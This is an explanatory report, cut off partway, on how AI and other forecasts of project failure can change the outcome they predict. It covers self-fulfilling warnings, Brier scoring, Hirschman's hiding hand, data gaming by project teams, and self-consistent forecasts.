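# When an AI forecast of project failure changes whether the project fails

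## What a failure forecast is and how it can change the result

A project failure forecast is an estimate, made before a project ends, of how likely the project is to exceed its budget, miss its deadline, deliver less than its sponsors promised or be abandoned. Managers, auditors and computer models produce such forecasts for railways, hospitals, software systems and weapons programmes. Unlike a forecast of rain, a failure forecast can change the result, because the people who read it can act in ways that make the project more or less likely to fail.

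In a hypothetical case, a regional health authority is replacing its patient-records system. The board has approved a budget of 40 million euros and a schedule of thirty months. It will count the project as a failure if the cost passes 44 million, if the system arrives more than three months late, if fewer than nine in ten clinics can use it, or if the board abandons the work. In month ten, a forecasting model gives a 70% chance of failure, and the board receives this forecast.

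Suppose the board mounts a rescue. It hires a team that has installed the same software elsewhere and settles a dispute with the main supplier, and the system goes live on time for 43 million. The model's log now holds a 70% warning followed by a success, which looks like a miss. Suppose instead the board cancels. Abandonment counts as failure, so the log shows a hit, though nobody will ever learn whether the system would have come in under 44 million. (If the authority keeps data only on finished projects, the log shows nothing at all.)

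Even if the board takes no action, people lower in the organization may react to the forecast. The finance department freezes recruitment until the outlook improves, and two senior engineers who have heard about the 70% forecast move to safer projects. The system arrives ten months late and costs 52 million. The forecast is again correct, but it helped cause the failure it predicted.

Finally, the report may go unread, and the project then proceeds as it would have without a forecast. This is the only case in which the result is direct evidence of the project's *unwarned risk*, the chance that it fails if nobody responsible for it sees the forecast. The model, the evidence and the 70% were the same in every case, but the logged result depended on what people did with the forecast.

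### Failure and overrun

In the rest of this report, a project fails if it misses a stated limit on cost, time or benefit, or is abandoned. A project that costs 43 million fails under a limit of 42 million but succeeds under one of 44 million, so a failure rate means little without the limits used to calculate it. Researchers and governments set those limits differently, and their rates are comparable only where the limits match.

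An overrun is the amount by which the final cost or duration exceeds the approved estimate, as a percentage of that estimate. The starved version of the records project cost 52 million against an estimate of 40 million, an overrun of 30%, and took forty months instead of the estimated thirty, or 33% over. The rescued version overran its budget by 7.5% but did not fail, because the board had allowed 10%.

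A warning can change the approved estimate. If the board had reacted to the 70% forecast by raising the budget to 50 million, a final cost of 52 million would be an overrun of only 4%. Anyone who builds or buys a forecasting system therefore has to specify in writing which estimate the final cost will be compared with, and the date of that estimate.

### Why projects start with low estimates and carry on regardless

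Planners tend to expect lower cost, shorter duration and larger benefits than comparable projects have had, a tendency called optimism bias. The planning fallacy, a term the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in the 1970s, is a narrower idea about how people form such expectations. People estimate a task from the steps in their plan and neglect how long similar tasks took, even when they know those tasks ran late. Reference class forecasting addresses this problem by predicting from the spread of results in similar finished projects.

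Some low estimates are deliberate. A department competing for funds, or a contractor competing for work, may submit a cost it does not believe because it would lose with the true one. The literature on large projects calls this strategic misrepresentation. From outside it looks just like optimism, since both leave a budget that is too small, but people respond to a warning differently in the two cases. An honest optimist may learn something from a forecast of a 70% chance of failure, while a sponsor who lowered the estimate on purpose already knew it was too low and has a reason to keep the forecast from the people who approve the money.

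People who get bad news about a project may respond with escalation of commitment, which means continuing to invest in a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. The classic experiment is Barry Staw's from 1976, which Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*. Staw had 240 students play the financial officer of a company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive development money, while others inherited the choice. All of them then saw good or bad results and divided a further sum between the divisions. Students who had made the choice themselves and seen bad results put the most money into the division they had chosen.

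That finding has not held up well. When Dhanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 people, those who had made the first choice did give that division more, roughly $2 million more out of $20 million. But participants gave more after good results than after bad ones, the reverse of Staw's pattern, and they showed no extra commitment to their own choice when it was failing. An earlier attempt with 365 people, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), found no escalation; people put more into the more promising projects. Sponsors may still escalate, but the experiments are too weak a basis for assuming that a warned sponsor will put more money into a failing project.

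### Forecasts that help decide their own result

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) gave the general phenomenon its best-known name. He tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals make it insolvent. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that provokes behaviour which makes it true. He noted that the prophet will cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the start, which can mislead anyone who judges the prediction by what happened. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that the predicted event does not happen.

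For projects, it helps to loosen Merton's definition slightly and call a forecast self-fulfilling if releasing it makes the predicted outcome more likely, whether or not the forecast was false to begin with. If the records system had a 50% risk of failure without the warning, and the hiring freeze and departures raised that to 80%, the warning was self-fulfilling even though the project was already in real trouble. A forecast is self-defeating if releasing it makes the predicted outcome less likely, as in the rescue.

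Economists had worried about this before Merton. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the argument to Oskar Morgenstern, who held in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because nobody affected by them sees them, from public ones, which can change events. They and Herbert Simon also argued that a public prediction can still come true if the forecaster allows for the reaction to it, which is the idea behind a self-consistent forecast. A private prediction would estimate unwarned risk. In practice a failure forecast is nearly always public in this sense, even if only six people see it, because those six usually control the staff and the money.

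Machine learning researchers took up the problem much later. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called predictions "performative" if they influence the outcome they aim to predict. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise. The standard theory of machine learning assumes that a model's output doesn't affect the world, so next year's data will resemble the data the model learned from. Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption and let the data depend on which model is in use. They also pointed out that engineers who ignore this effect see it as unexplained drift in the data and usually respond by retraining the model.

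A performative prediction is one whose release changes the outcome it predicts, in either direction. Often people make the prediction to bring about that change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), uses the example of American school districts that estimate each pupil's chance of graduating so that they can help those whose chance is low. The districts want their predictions of failure to turn out false, and a public body that pays for warnings about its building programme wants the same. The difficulty in both cases is that the better the help works, the less the results resemble the predictions.

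Forecasting can also change the data that a model uses. The same survey describes bank customers who change their payment patterns once they know that a model uses them. A project manager who learns that late milestones raise the risk score could start reporting milestones as complete a little early, which would lower the score without making the project any less likely to fail.

### A self-defeating warning and a wrong one

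Two projects can each receive a 70% warning and succeed for different reasons. In the first, the risk without a warning really was 70%, but the warning led to a new supplier and an extra team, which cut the risk to 20%. That warning was valuable and self-defeating, because it made the failure it predicted less likely. In the second, the warning was wrong. The risk without it was only 15%, but the model had classified a routine pause as a crisis. Nobody acted on the warning, and the project finished as it would have anyway. The log entries for the two projects are identical.

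A project can also succeed by luck. If its true chance of failing is 70%, it will succeed three times in ten without intervention, so a single success after a warning cannot show that the warning was mistaken. The categories can overlap. If the risk was 40% without a warning, the model put it at 70%, and an alarmed board spent heavily to cut the risk to 10%, the forecast was both too high and self-defeating, and the board may have spent more than the project needed.

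Telling these cases apart requires knowing what would have happened without the warning, which nobody can observe for any one project. A dated record of what people did between the warning and the end of the project narrows the possibilities. If staffing, scope, money and suppliers all stayed the same, it is hard to believe that the warning saved the project. If any of them changed, the warning may have saved it, although managers also change those things for other reasons. Anyone whose prediction of failure turns out wrong has a strong incentive to claim that the warning saved the project, and that claim deserves no credit without such a record.

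Self-fulfilling warnings are harder to catch, because nothing looks amiss. Few people investigate a forecast that came true.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration, one of two common measures for judging forecasts stated as probabilities, is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the event occurs. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) defines a forecast as calibrated if the event occurs in a fraction *v* of all the cases given probability *v*. Suppose a model gives each of twenty projects a 30% chance of failure. If six fail, the failure rate is 30% and the model is calibrated at that level. If twelve fail, the rate is 60% and the model's forecasts were far too low.

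Calibration is hard to judge from a small number of projects. Even if each of the twenty projects truly has a 30% risk of failure, and their outcomes are independent, between four and eight will fail only about 78% of the time. An organisation that finishes a dozen projects a year will need several years of results before it can say much about calibration.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, attaches a number to each forecast. Write 1 for failure and 0 for success, subtract the result from the stated chance, square the difference, and average over all the forecasts:

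Brier score = average of (stated chance − result)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of failure and the outcome, which is 1 for failure and 0 for success. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the project fails and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it succeeds. If ten projects receive 70% forecasts and seven fail, the average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Forecasting 50% for every project always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline.

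Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated and still score differently. If fifty of a hundred projects fail, a forecaster who gives every project a 50% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another forecaster gives 90% to fifty projects, of which forty-five fail, and 10% to the other fifty, of which five fail. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores better, at 0.09, and the forecasts are more useful because they show the board which projects are more likely to fail.

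Neither calculation accounts for what people did after hearing the forecast. The model's penalty was 0.49 for the project that the health authority rescued and 0.09 for the one that the hiring freeze helped cause to fail.

### Who makes the forecasts and who acts on them

Planners make the earliest forecasts when they add a range or a contingency sum to the estimate submitted for approval. Once work begins, the project team keeps revising its expected final cost and finish date. The team knows the most about the project and has the most to lose from bad news about it. Auditors and independent reviewers are less involved in the project. Many of them report a colour or a verdict, such as "red" or "at serious risk". Nobody can score these reports for calibration until someone decides what chance of failure each label stands for.

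Statistical models are trained on records of past projects, such as monthly spending, slipped milestones and contract changes, and can produce a new forecast for every project in a portfolio each month. Hong Kong's government uses a system of this general type for its public works. Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can also process minutes, contracts and progress reports and give a chance of failure with reasons. They are easy to consult informally, so a manager can paste in a plan, get an alarming answer and change course the same afternoon. If the project then goes well, the organisation will have no record of the forecast that helped it unless someone saved the exchange.

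The people who act on a forecast each control something different. The project manager can reorder the work and move staff. The sponsor, the senior official or executive who answers for the project, can defend it, shrink it or ask to end it. Funders can release a reserve or hold back the next payment. Suppliers who hear of trouble may ask for payment in advance or send their best crews elsewhere, and engineers can resign. A forecast of a 70% chance of failure, shown to the project manager in month ten with money still in reserve, gives the manager an opportunity to fix problems, while the same forecast leaked to the main supplier may only raise the supplier's price.

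## Tracing how the forecast will act on the project

Anyone who plans to release a failure forecast should first list who will see it, what each reader controls and how they are likely to respond. Some routes from a reader's response to the project's result raise the chance of failure, others lower it, and several can do either.

### Budgets and deadlines

A board that believes a forecast of overrun may raise the budget or move the deadline, and some governments add a standard uplift to project budgets before work starts. The extra money or time makes the project less likely to exceed its budget or deadline. It can also make the project more expensive through Parkinson's law, C. Northcote Parkinson's observation in the 1950s that work expands to fill the time available.

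Abdel-Hamid and Madnick used a computer simulation to quantify this effect in *Impact of schedule estimation on software project behavior* (1985; published as a journal article in 1986). They simulated the development of a 64,000-instruction program. The initial estimate was 2,359 man-days (one person's work for one day), and the project took 3,795.

When Abdel-Hamid and Madnick ran the same project with a 50% safety margin added to the estimate, it consumed 5,080 man-days instead of 3,795. A manager who saw the earlier result might sensibly add that margin, because it would raise the estimate to about 3,538 man-days, only 7% below 3,795, and so seem to remove most of the problem.

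The padded estimate was more accurate in percentage terms. The estimating error fell from 38% to about 30% of the man-days the project consumed, and the overrun fell from 61% to 44% of the estimate. But the same software took 1,285 more man-days, an increase of 34%, and the gap between estimate and result grew from 1,436 man-days to about 1,540. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick compared estimates with consumption and set no failure limit. If a sponsor had allowed an overrun of 50%, the project with the unpadded estimate would have failed, while the one with the padded estimate would have succeeded despite using more labor.

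The extra cost comes from how the simulated managers and staff respond to the plan. When a plan has more man-days, managers hire more people. Experienced staff then spend time training the new hires, and the larger team spends more of its day on communication, since eight people form 28 pairs who may need to talk to each other and twelve people form 66. The plan also affects how hard people work. A team that is behind a tight schedule works overtime and spends less of the day on breaks and personal business. A team with a generous schedule has less reason to do either, so it uses up some of the margin.

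Abdel-Hamid and Madnick got these results from a simulation, and the 34% follows from the rules they wrote for hiring, communication and effort. A real project would not necessarily cost 34% more if its sponsor added half to the estimate. But the simulation shows that fairly ordinary management behaviour could be enough to make an estimate change the cost of the work, and that choosing the more accurate estimate could then make the project more expensive.

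Some evidence from real teams suggests that time pressure raises productivity only up to a point. In a 2009 study of software teams by Ning Nan and Donald Harter, teams whose clients had bargained their time estimates down by up to 20% were more productive than teams that kept their own estimates, but productivity tended to fall again with deeper cuts. In an experiment by Magne Jørgensen and Dag Sjøberg, programmers made more errors when the researchers set the time estimate 40% below what the programmers' earlier work suggested. So an extension could rescue a team that is rushing and making mistakes, but a team that was already comfortable might just use up the extra months.

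Those cases all involve a change to the plan. A forecast might also change how fast people work merely by changing when they expect to finish. Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010) tested this in four experiments in *Finishing on time*. They used anchoring, which pulls people's estimates towards an early or late starting value, to make some participants predict an early finish and others a late one. They then recorded when people started or finished the task, but did not classify any result as a failure.

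The shifted predictions changed completion times for tasks that people did in one session, but not for tasks that needed several. Buehler and colleagues concluded that a prediction helps people get started but loses influence as a long project with many stages goes on.

A thirty-month records project has hundreds of sessions. If these results carry over, telling the team in month ten that it will finish in month forty should do little by itself to slow it down or speed it up. The forecast would have to change something that stays in place, such as a contract date, a staffing plan or a budget. That fits the simulation, in which the estimate affects hiring and workload throughout the project. Moving patient data to the new system over a weekend is closer to a single session, so the predicted finish might affect the pace directly. However, the participants were predicting their own tasks, and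 nobody's funding depended on the answer. The effect of a 70% forecast that comes up at every board meeting for a year may not fade in the same way.

A forecast can also convince a team that it can no longer meet its deadline. In *How Being Busy Can Increase Motivation and Reduce Task Completion Time*, Wilcox, Laran and colleagues (2016) analysed more than half a million tasks from thousands of users of a task-management application. After missing a deadline, busy people took less time to finish the task than people who were not busy. These were mostly small tasks, so the result is only weak evidence about large projects, but it suggests watching a crew that has little else to do while it waits for a late delivery.

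### Staffing and senior attention

Adding people is an obvious response to a bad forecast, but whether it helps depends largely on how much time is left. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, warned in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. If a new engineer produces nothing useful for two months and takes up half of an experienced colleague's time while learning, the project is one engineer-month worse off at the end of those two months. It recovers the loss by the end of the third month and gains only after that, before counting any extra communication. The hire is therefore probably worth making in month ten of a thirty-month project, but does harm with ten weeks to go.

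Departures tend to affect a project sooner than recruitment does. An engineer who hears about a 70% forecast of failure can leave within a notice period, whereas a replacement may take four months to find and two more to train. A forecast can therefore raise the risk of failure at first and lower it months later, even if the board has approved every post the project needs. The sponsor can reduce the early risk by telling the team about the forecast and the new posts at the same time.

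Attention from senior managers can be more useful than money. A sponsor can settle a dispute between two departments in an afternoon, or drop a feature that nobody below board level has the authority to drop. But the sponsor can also demand weekly reports. If three team leaders each spend a day a week preparing them, the project loses three working days a week from the people it can least spare. Some senior managers will ignore the warning, and then the forecast has no effect through them.

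Help for a project that is forecast to fail may be taken from another project. If the health authority moves its best data-migration specialist from a hospital laboratory project to the records system, the forecast for the records system has also raised the laboratory project's risk. Anyone listing the routes by which forecasts affect a portfolio of projects should include those that run between projects, because an organisation can easily count a rescue as a success and overlook the delay it caused elsewhere.

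### Funders and suppliers

Lending offers a close comparison. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose model gives a loan applicant a high chance of default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, which makes the repayments harder to meet and can itself cause the default. Each step is reasonable from the bank's point of view.

A supplier can do the same to a project. Suppose the records system would have cost 43 million euros, under its failure limit of 44 million, and the main supplier still has 10 million of work to price. The supplier hears about the forecast and adds 15% for the risk of late payment or early termination. The extra 1.5 million raises the project's cost to 44.5 million, so it fails even though nothing about the software has changed.

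A funder's response to the forecast can make failure less likely or more likely. Releasing a reserve early gives the project manager time to use it. Withholding the next payment until the outlook improves may deprive the project of the money it needs to recover. There can be good reasons to withhold payment, especially if the funder suspects that the team is wasting money, but it helps to ask beforehand what the team is supposed to do during the wait.

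The order in which people hear the forecast matters because suppliers usually have less reason than the sponsor to want the project saved cheaply. A forecast that reaches the sponsor a month before the supplier gives the sponsor time to settle the price of the remaining work. Withholding it from the supplier for longer may be impossible or unfair if the contract promises early notice of problems.

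### Cancellation and the hiding hand

Cancellation is the most drastic way a forecast can affect a project. Deciding how to count cancelled projects is a difficult measurement problem, but the board's more immediate problem is whether it is about to abandon a project worth finishing.

The best-known argument for worrying about this comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) argues that ignorance of difficulties can be useful. The "hiding hand" is his name for whatever conceals the difficulties until it is too late to avoid them. Planners underestimate both the trouble ahead and their own ability to deal with it. If someone corrected only the first mistake, they would never start. Because nobody does, they start, get stuck and invent a way out, and the project may end up as good as they had hoped or better.

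Hirschman's main example was the Karnaphuli paper mill, in what is now Bangladesh. Its planners expected to make pulp from local bamboo, but then 85% of the bamboo forests meant to supply it died. The mill found other sources and ended up with a more varied supply of raw material. Hirschman thought the planners would probably never have built the mill if they had foreseen the loss. But even Lavagnon Ika, a project management scholar who defends Hirschman, later called the mill a disastrous failure.

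If Hirschman is right, an accurate failure forecast could do harm by stopping good projects. The danger is greater when the forecast only lists coming difficulties, because it leaves out the ingenuity people would use to overcome them. A forecast based on the final results of similar projects already reflects that ingenuity, since the people on those projects were solving problems too. But a model trained only on final costs still has no information about whether an expensive project turned out to be unexpectedly useful.

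Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, looked for unexpected benefits in data on 2,062 large infrastructure projects in 104 countries. They compared inflation-adjusted construction costs with the estimate at the decision to build, and measured benefits by first-year use, such as passengers or electricity generated. On average, costs were 39% above the estimate and benefits 10% below. Railways did worse, costing 40% more than planned and attracting 34% fewer passengers.

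Only 327 of the projects had figures for both costs and benefits. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein counted a project as a case of Hirschman's "benevolent" hiding hand if its benefits rose more than its costs, relative to the estimates. They found that 22% met this test and assigned the other 78% to a "malevolent" hiding hand, which conceals both the difficulties and the lack of any solution to them. Some of the 22% did very well. The Karlsruhe–Bretten light railway in Germany cost 78% more than planned, but its benefits were 158% higher, and Denmark's Great Belt bridge went 45% over on cost and 90% over on benefits. But a planner who counts on higher benefits to make up for cost overruns is expecting something that happened in only a minority of the projects.

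Flyvbjerg (2016), in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, concluded that ignorance leads people to start projects they should not have started. Three replies followed in the same journal. Lepenies (2018) argued that qualitative work like Hirschman's should not be judged by large samples. Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, accepted that Hirschman's evidence was thin but thought Flyvbjerg had left out wider effects on development. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, objected to the narrow measures of cost and benefit, and reported that the hiding hand was the more common pattern in 161 projects financed by the World Bank.

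Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, gave a good answer to Ika's data. The figures came from project supervisors, who rated the performance of a project they knew from memory on a scale of 1 to 7. Ika counted 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so a supervisor answering at random would report success 57% of the time. People also tend to remember their own projects favorably. Flyvbjerg also cited a review by the transport economist Roger Vickerman, who found that wider effects typically add 10–20% to a project's benefits when they exist at all. That could justify a marginal project but not most of the bad ones.

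A more recent test is harder to dismiss. *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) estimated the costs and forty years of benefits of 43 dams. It counted a cost overrun as significant if it exceeded 10%, and a dam as a failure if its lifetime benefits were worth less than its costs. Twenty-three dams had significant cost overruns. Fourteen of those were still worth more than they cost, with a combined net gain of $11.3 billion. The other nine failed, losing a combined $2.3 billion, most of it on the Guavio dam in Colombia.

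Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had classed 82% of their 78 dams as malevolent, and much of the disagreement between the two sets of results comes from the rule for classifying dams. La Higuera, a hydropower project in Chile, was supposed to cost $171 million and bring benefits of $305 million, but it cost $309 million and brought $476 million. Costs rose by 81% and benefits by only 56%, so it would be malevolent under Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's rule, even though the net gain was $167 million instead of the planned $134 million. Their rule would leave only seven benevolent cases among the 23 dams with significant cost overruns, half of the fourteen that Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins counted.

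The dam study's question is more useful to someone deciding whether to cancel, because a project can go far over budget and still be worth having. But its sample is small and comes from one lender and one industry. Dams that produce cheap electricity for decades also have more time to make up for a bad start than most projects do, and few software systems last forty years. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein have better evidence that planners shouldn't count on a rescue. Neither study includes the projects that an accurate forecast stopped before they began, which are the ones Hirschman was worried about.

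Stopping a project halfway is also different from refusing to start it. Suppose the health authority has spent 15 million by month ten and now expects a final cost of 52 million for a system worth 45 million. The authority should not have started, because the system is worth less than its total cost. But finishing it would cost only another 37 million, so the authority should carry on. If the system were worth only 30 million, it should stop. The 15 million already spent is irrelevant in both cases, which distinguishes this reasoning from escalation of commitment. A forecast of a 70% chance of failure does not include the remaining cost or the benefit, so a board that cancels on the percentage alone is guessing at both.

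### Teams that alter the progress data

The project team often enters the data that the model uses. To lower the risk score, it can report milestones early, hold an invoice until after the reporting date, or split a difficult milestone in two and report the easy half as complete. If the model counts contract changes, the team can combine five into one. Any of these tricks makes failure more likely if it delays help for the project.

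Machine learning researchers use the term strategic classification for cases where people change the information a model receives in order to get a better decision from it. Sometimes people want to look riskier than they are. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a patient who exaggerates symptoms before leaving hospital, knowing that high-risk patients receive extra care. A project team that expects a bad score to bring two more engineers has the same incentive. If the exaggeration works, the engineers may well lower the project's risk, while a more honest team that needed them goes without.

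A team will probably exaggerate its problems in its reports if the board sent help to the last team with a bad score, and conceal them if the board cancelled that team's project or replaced its manager. Before installing any model, an organisation can learn a good deal about this route from its own recent history.

Sponsors can leave the progress reports alone and change the baseline they are compared with. Flyvbjerg accuses the organisers of the London 2012 Olympics of rebaselining, which means measuring the result against a newer budget instead of the original. A large overrun then looked like a small underrun. He makes the same charge about the Øresund bridge between Denmark and Sweden. A new baseline is sometimes legitimate, for instance when a government doubles the size of a hospital, but the old one should remain available in a dated copy that the project team cannot edit.

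The best protection against false progress reports is to compare them with records that someone else keeps, such as suppliers' delivery notes, payments, test results or the number of clinics logging in. If a team reports a burst of completed milestones in the last week before each scoring date, with no matching change in those records, that is worth discussing with the team. The progress may be real, since a team that knows the forecast depends partly on testing might start testing earlier, which would improve the project as well as the score.

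### Adding the routes together

Rough numbers help show which routes matter. Suppose the records project has a 50% risk of failing if the forecast isn't released. The sponsor thinks releasing it would create a 40% chance that the board sends a specialist team, which would lower the risk by 30 percentage points, and a 30% chance that key engineers leave, which would raise it by 20. The expected changes are −12 and +6 points, so releasing the forecast would lower the risk to about 44%. If the sponsor could persuade the engineers to stay, the risk would be 38%.

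These numbers are guesses, and the effects may not simply add up, since a specialist team is less useful if the people who know the old system have left. Writing the numbers down is still worthwhile because it shows when a forecast's harmful effects would arrive before its helpful ones. It may be better to delay such a forecast by two weeks, until the help is ready, or to give it to fewer people.

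The table below has example entries for the records project. Anyone using it for a real project should replace these with names and dates before the first release, when nobody yet has a result to explain away.

| Route | Who acts | Effect on the chance of failure | How soon | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger budget | Board | Lowers it under the new limit, but may raise spending | Next board meeting | Cost per working clinic, against the original estimate |
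| Later deadline | Board | Lowers it if the old date was unworkable; otherwise the team may absorb the time | Weeks | Work finished per month, before and after |
| Extra staff | Sponsor | Raises it at first, then lowers it | Three to six months | Start dates; hours that experienced staff spend on training |
| Departures | Engineers | Raises it | One notice period | Resignations and transfer requests after the release date |
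| Senior attention | Sponsor | Lowers it if decisions come faster; raises it if reporting grows | Days | Age of unresolved decisions; hours spent on reports |
| Help taken from another project | Portfolio manager | Lowers it here, raises it there | Weeks | Staff transfers; the other project's schedule |
| Funding | Funder | Lowers it if a reserve arrives early; raises it if payments stop | Next payment date | Payment records |
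| Supplier terms | Main supplier | Usually raises it | Next price negotiation | Quotes from before and after the supplier heard |
| Cancellation | Board | Makes failure certain | Next board meeting | Minutes stating the remaining cost and expected benefit |
| Altered progress data | Project team | Raises it if the team hides trouble; may lower it if exaggeration brings help | Next reporting date | Mismatch with payments, test results or logins |

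## Choosing what the forecast should state

"A 60% chance of failure" is ambiguous if the forecast may change the result. It could mean that 60% of such projects fail when nobody warns the people responsible, that 60% still fail after those people have read the forecast and reacted to it, or that 60% fail if the board takes a particular action, such as carrying on with the present plan. Even a good estimate of one of these quantities will mislead a reader who mistakes it for another.

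A simplified example for the records project shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose the project's unwarned risk of failure is 60%, and a specialist rescue team would cut that to 20%. The board is more likely to pay for the team when it sees a higher chance of failure. For simplicity, assume its chance of paying equals the announced chance of failure. The risk after release then depends on which figure the forecaster releases.

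### Unwarned risk

The unwarned risk suits a forecast that works as an alarm. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, studied software that gives predictions to someone who can act on them, such as a doctor monitoring patients in intensive care. Such software succeeds when its warnings do not come true, so they saw no need for the predictions to match the results. They call the unwarned risk the "baseline predictor" and write it as

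E[Y | X, do(D = 0)]

Y is 1 if the bad event happens and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E is the chance of the event. X is what the forecaster knows about the case, and do(D = 0) means the system is switched off.

Boeken and colleagues proved that an alarm should state the unwarned risk, which is the risk of failure if no alarm is given, when the person who hears it can lower the risk to a known level and wants to act sparingly. That person should act whenever the unwarned risk is above that level. If a rescue team always lowers the risk to 20%, the board should send it to every project with an unwarned risk above 20% and to no others. This gives the lowest possible failure rate with the fewest rescues.

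In the proof, preventing failures takes priority over saving money on rescues, however much a rescue costs. A project with a 25% risk of failure would get the rescue team even though the team could lower that risk by only 5 percentage points. A board with a limited budget needs to know more than the risk of failure without a warning before it spends anything.

The unwarned risk is more useful for deciding which projects to review. Suppose a central office can review only projects with a risk above 50%, and two projects have the same problems and the same 60% unwarned risk. One has an attentive board, and the other has a board that ignores every warning. If the forecaster allows for the boards' reactions, the forecast for the project with the attentive board drops to about 43%. The office then skips that project, although its forecast was low only because the forecaster expected a warning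 to prompt a rescue.

"Unwarned" also needs a definition. Even without a model, the project has its usual monthly meetings and audits, and someone on the team may notice the trouble. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, object to judging models against a world with no model, because nobody can observe that world once the model is in use. They would compare a model with the organisation's current practice, which might be a manual rule or no action. A practical response is to define the unwarned risk as the risk under the organisation's practice before the system arrived, and to write down what that practice was.

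### The response curve

People who cannot change the result but have to prepare for it need a forecast that includes the effect of the warning itself. A treasurer may have to set aside money for failures across a hundred projects like this one, each of which would lose 10 million euros if it failed. Based on forecasts of 60% that leave out this effect, the treasurer would reserve 600 million euros. If the warnings work, far fewer than sixty projects will fail, and much of that money will go unused.

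The response curve g(p) gives the actual chance of failure when the announced chance is p. In this example the board pays for the team with probability p, which leaves a risk of 20%, and otherwise the risk stays at 60%:

g(p) = 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.4p

Announcing 60% therefore leads to failure in 36% of projects. If the forecaster then announces 36% for the next projects, 45.6% will fail, because the milder warning prompts fewer rescues. The self-consistent forecast is the figure that comes true when announced, and the forecaster can find it by solving p = 0.6 − 0.4p, which gives p = 0.6/1.4, or about 43%.

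Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, defend self-consistent forecasts as honest. They consider an expert, human or AI, who knows how a prediction will affect the outcome. An expert who announces 60% while believing that the announcement will make the probability 36% is reporting a number they do not believe. If the gap between the announced and believed probabilities could be any size, readers could conclude nothing from the forecast.

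This argument is convincing for the treasurer, because a forecast of 43% leads to a reserve of 429 million euros and failures will cost about that much. It is less convincing for the board, because the self-consistent forecast prompts fewer rescues than a forecast of 60% would. The table shows what happens to a hundred such projects if each failure costs 10 million euros and each rescue 1.5 million.

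| Announced chance | Rescues | Failures | Expected Brier score | Cost of failures and rescues (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 0.600 | 600 |
| 42.9% | 42.9 | 42.9 | 0.2449 | 493 |
| 44.4% | 44.4 | 42.2 | 0.2444 | 489 |
| 60% | 60 | 36 | 0.288 | 450 |
| 100% | 100 | 20 | 0.800 | 350 |

Stating the unwarned risk of 60% costs 43 million less than stating the self-consistent 43%, even though it is a worse prediction of what will happen. Announcing certain failure costs least of all, but it is false and would stop working. If the forecaster announced 100% for a few years and only a fifth of the projects failed, the board would learn to ignore the warnings, and the response curve would flatten and the benefit would fade. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the basic theory of performative prediction leaves this out, because in that theory people respond to the same model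 in the same way whenever it is released.

The curve also depends on who sees the forecast. If the supplier sees it as well as the board, the curve may slope upwards instead. g(0) equals the unwarned risk here, but it need not in general. A board that reads "0%" may cancel reviews it would otherwise have held, which could make the project more likely to fail than if there had been no forecast.

### When an announced figure can come true

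Morgenstern's argument against economic forecasting rests on an endless regress, in which the forecaster allows for people's reaction, they react to the adjusted forecast, the forecaster adjusts again, and so on. But a public prediction can still come true if the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announced figure never causes a jump in the result. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed this for prices, and Herbert Simon showed it the same year for elections, where a published poll may draw voters towards the leader or rally them behind the candidate who is losing.

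Simon's argument can be drawn on a square graph, with the announced chance of failure on the horizontal axis and the resulting chance on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. A forecast is self-consistent if the two chances are equal, which puts it on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response curve shows the resulting chance for each announced chance. It starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, because no chance can be below 0, and ends on the right edge, on or below the diagonal, because no chance can be above 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one self-consistent forecast exists.

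Organisations often change their response abruptly at a threshold, though. Suppose the authority sends the rescue team if the forecast reaches 50% and otherwise does nothing. The risk of failure is then 60% if the announced figure is below 50%, and 20% if it is 50% or higher. No announced figure can match the resulting risk, because every figure below 50% is too low and every figure from 50% up is too high.

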